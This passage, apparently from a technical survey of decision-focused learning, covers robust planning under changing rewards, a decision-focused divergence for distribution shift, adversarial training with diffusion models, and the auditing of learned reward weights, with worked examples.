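Planning has the same problem when the reward changes. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that moves in one of two directions at each step. A move covers 1.5 units in the first direction and 5 in the second, but the model allows only one step size for both. If the reward depends only on the first direction, decision-focused training sets the step size close to 1.5.

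A second reward rises with the second coordinate up to 13, then becomes a large penalty. From 10, the model predicts that another step will end safely at 11.5, but the agent would land at 15.

Their remedy is to train a robust model for the highest average return over a range of rewards, while keeping the return under the original reward above a chosen level. They tested it with a simulator of brain tumours and a linear model of how patients respond to chemotherapy. The reward combined tumour shrinkage with a penalty for high drug concentrations, and the balance between them could change after training. For patients who could have only four to six doses, the robust model's plans reduced tumour diameter by about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary decision-focused training. For patients who could tolerate more doses, both reduced it by about 50 percent. The robust model kept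 at least 95 percent of the decision-focused model's return under the original reward.

The table shows part of what each model learned about the drug concentration at the next step.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused | Robust decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of current concentration | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Effect of giving a dose | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Effect of time since treatment began | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
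| Typical prediction error | 0.14 | 3.94 | 1.70 |

In the data, time has no effect of its own. A doctor who read the decision-focused model as a description of the body would conclude that the drug clears faster as treatment goes on. A doctor who read the robust model the same way would conclude that it clears more slowly. The robust model's error leads to fewer late doses, which helps when side effects matter. Training for many rewards made the robust model more reusable, but it still gets the effect of time wrong.

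This remedy also requires an accurate simulator during training, a separate plan for each reward at every update, and a range of rewards that includes the ones people will later want.

### Which shifts matter?

Even if the options and the goal stay the same, the costs may change. Standard measures of the difference between two populations do not show whether such a change affects decisions. The Wasserstein distance, for example, measures how far the cost vectors have to move to turn one population into the other. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, replace the distance moved with the decision loss. They pair each old cost vector with a new one and calculate

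average of [c_new·w∗(c_old) − c_new·w∗(c_new)].

Their decision-focused divergence is the lowest value of this average over all possible pairings. It is the smallest loss that could result from keeping the old decisions.

Suppose route B was faster for 60 percent of drivers and route A for the rest. Later, B is faster by 2 minutes for half of all drivers, A is faster by 1 minute for 20 percent, and A is faster by 5 minutes for 30 percent. If everyone keeps their old route, at least 10 percent of drivers are on B when A is faster. They lose at least 1 minute each, so the divergence, which is the smallest possible average loss, is 0.1 minutes. If each driver's new times were unrelated to the old ones, the average loss would be 1.42 minutes.

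Multiplying each driver's times by any positive factor gives a divergence of zero, even if the factor differs between drivers. In a newsvendor example, Liu and Liu raised the largest possible demand of each of three customer types by six units. The Wasserstein distance was 8.6, but none of the best orders changed, so the divergence was again zero.

A divergence of zero doesn't guarantee that the old decisions are safe. If the drivers who needed A swap travel times with an equal number who needed B, the population looks the same, but all of those drivers are now on the wrong route. In a test with records of Parkinson's patients and an artificial care-planning problem, keeping the plans from day 50 until day 150 led to an average loss of 0.036. The divergence was 0.008, much closer to that loss than the 0.463 obtained by treating the old and new records as unrelated. The measure also assumes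 that the feasible set stays the same, so it doesn't account for road closures.

Robust training prepares a predictor for distribution shifts by minimizing the decision loss under the worst distribution within some set around the training data. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) searches for that distribution with a diffusion model, a type of generative model. It adjusts the diffusion model to generate examples that lead to high decision loss, while a limit on the diffusion model's own training loss keeps the examples similar to real data. The predictor then trains on these examples.

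In simulations of allocating computing power to language models, this method improved both average and worst-case results compared with other robust methods. It requires repeatedly training a generative model and choosing how large a shift to prepare for. The decision problem stays fixed, so the method does not protect against new options or constraints.

### Reusing and auditing a learned reward

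A learned reward can have all these problems. The courier robot's true weights on deliveries and collections are both 1. Weights of (1, −3) still select the right run, because the delivery run scores 0 and the collection run scores −5. But an auditor who read these weights would conclude that the robot's designers wanted it to avoid collections.

The robot would act on that false preference if the options changed. Suppose it could also make a run of 3 deliveries with no collections. This new run is worth 3 and the original delivery run is worth 4, but the robot has learned to score the new run 3 and the original 0, so it would choose the worse run. A change in the environment's transition probabilities can have the same effect, as with the sturdier delivery van.

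Defenders of decision-focused training can reply that a reward model trained for accuracy also fails somewhere if it is too simple to represent the true reward. Where its errors fall depends on how common each kind of example is, which may have little to do with the plans a robot will compare later. The agent with one step size for two directions shows the same problem in a model of the environment. Accuracy training sets the step size to 3.25, the average of 1.5 and 5. This avoids the penalty at 13, but the model then predicts that one move in the first direction would take the agent out of a rewarded area that ends at 2.5, when the agent would really stop at 1.5. In the tumour simulator, two-stage models also earned less than the robust ones across the range of rewards.

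An accurate reward model may still fail to transfer, but some of its failures are easier to find. An auditor can compare its scores with new human judgements and look for disagreements. A decision-focused reward's scores may disagree with those judgements almost everywhere, even where the robot's choices are right, so disagreements give the auditor little help in predicting which new choices will go wrong.
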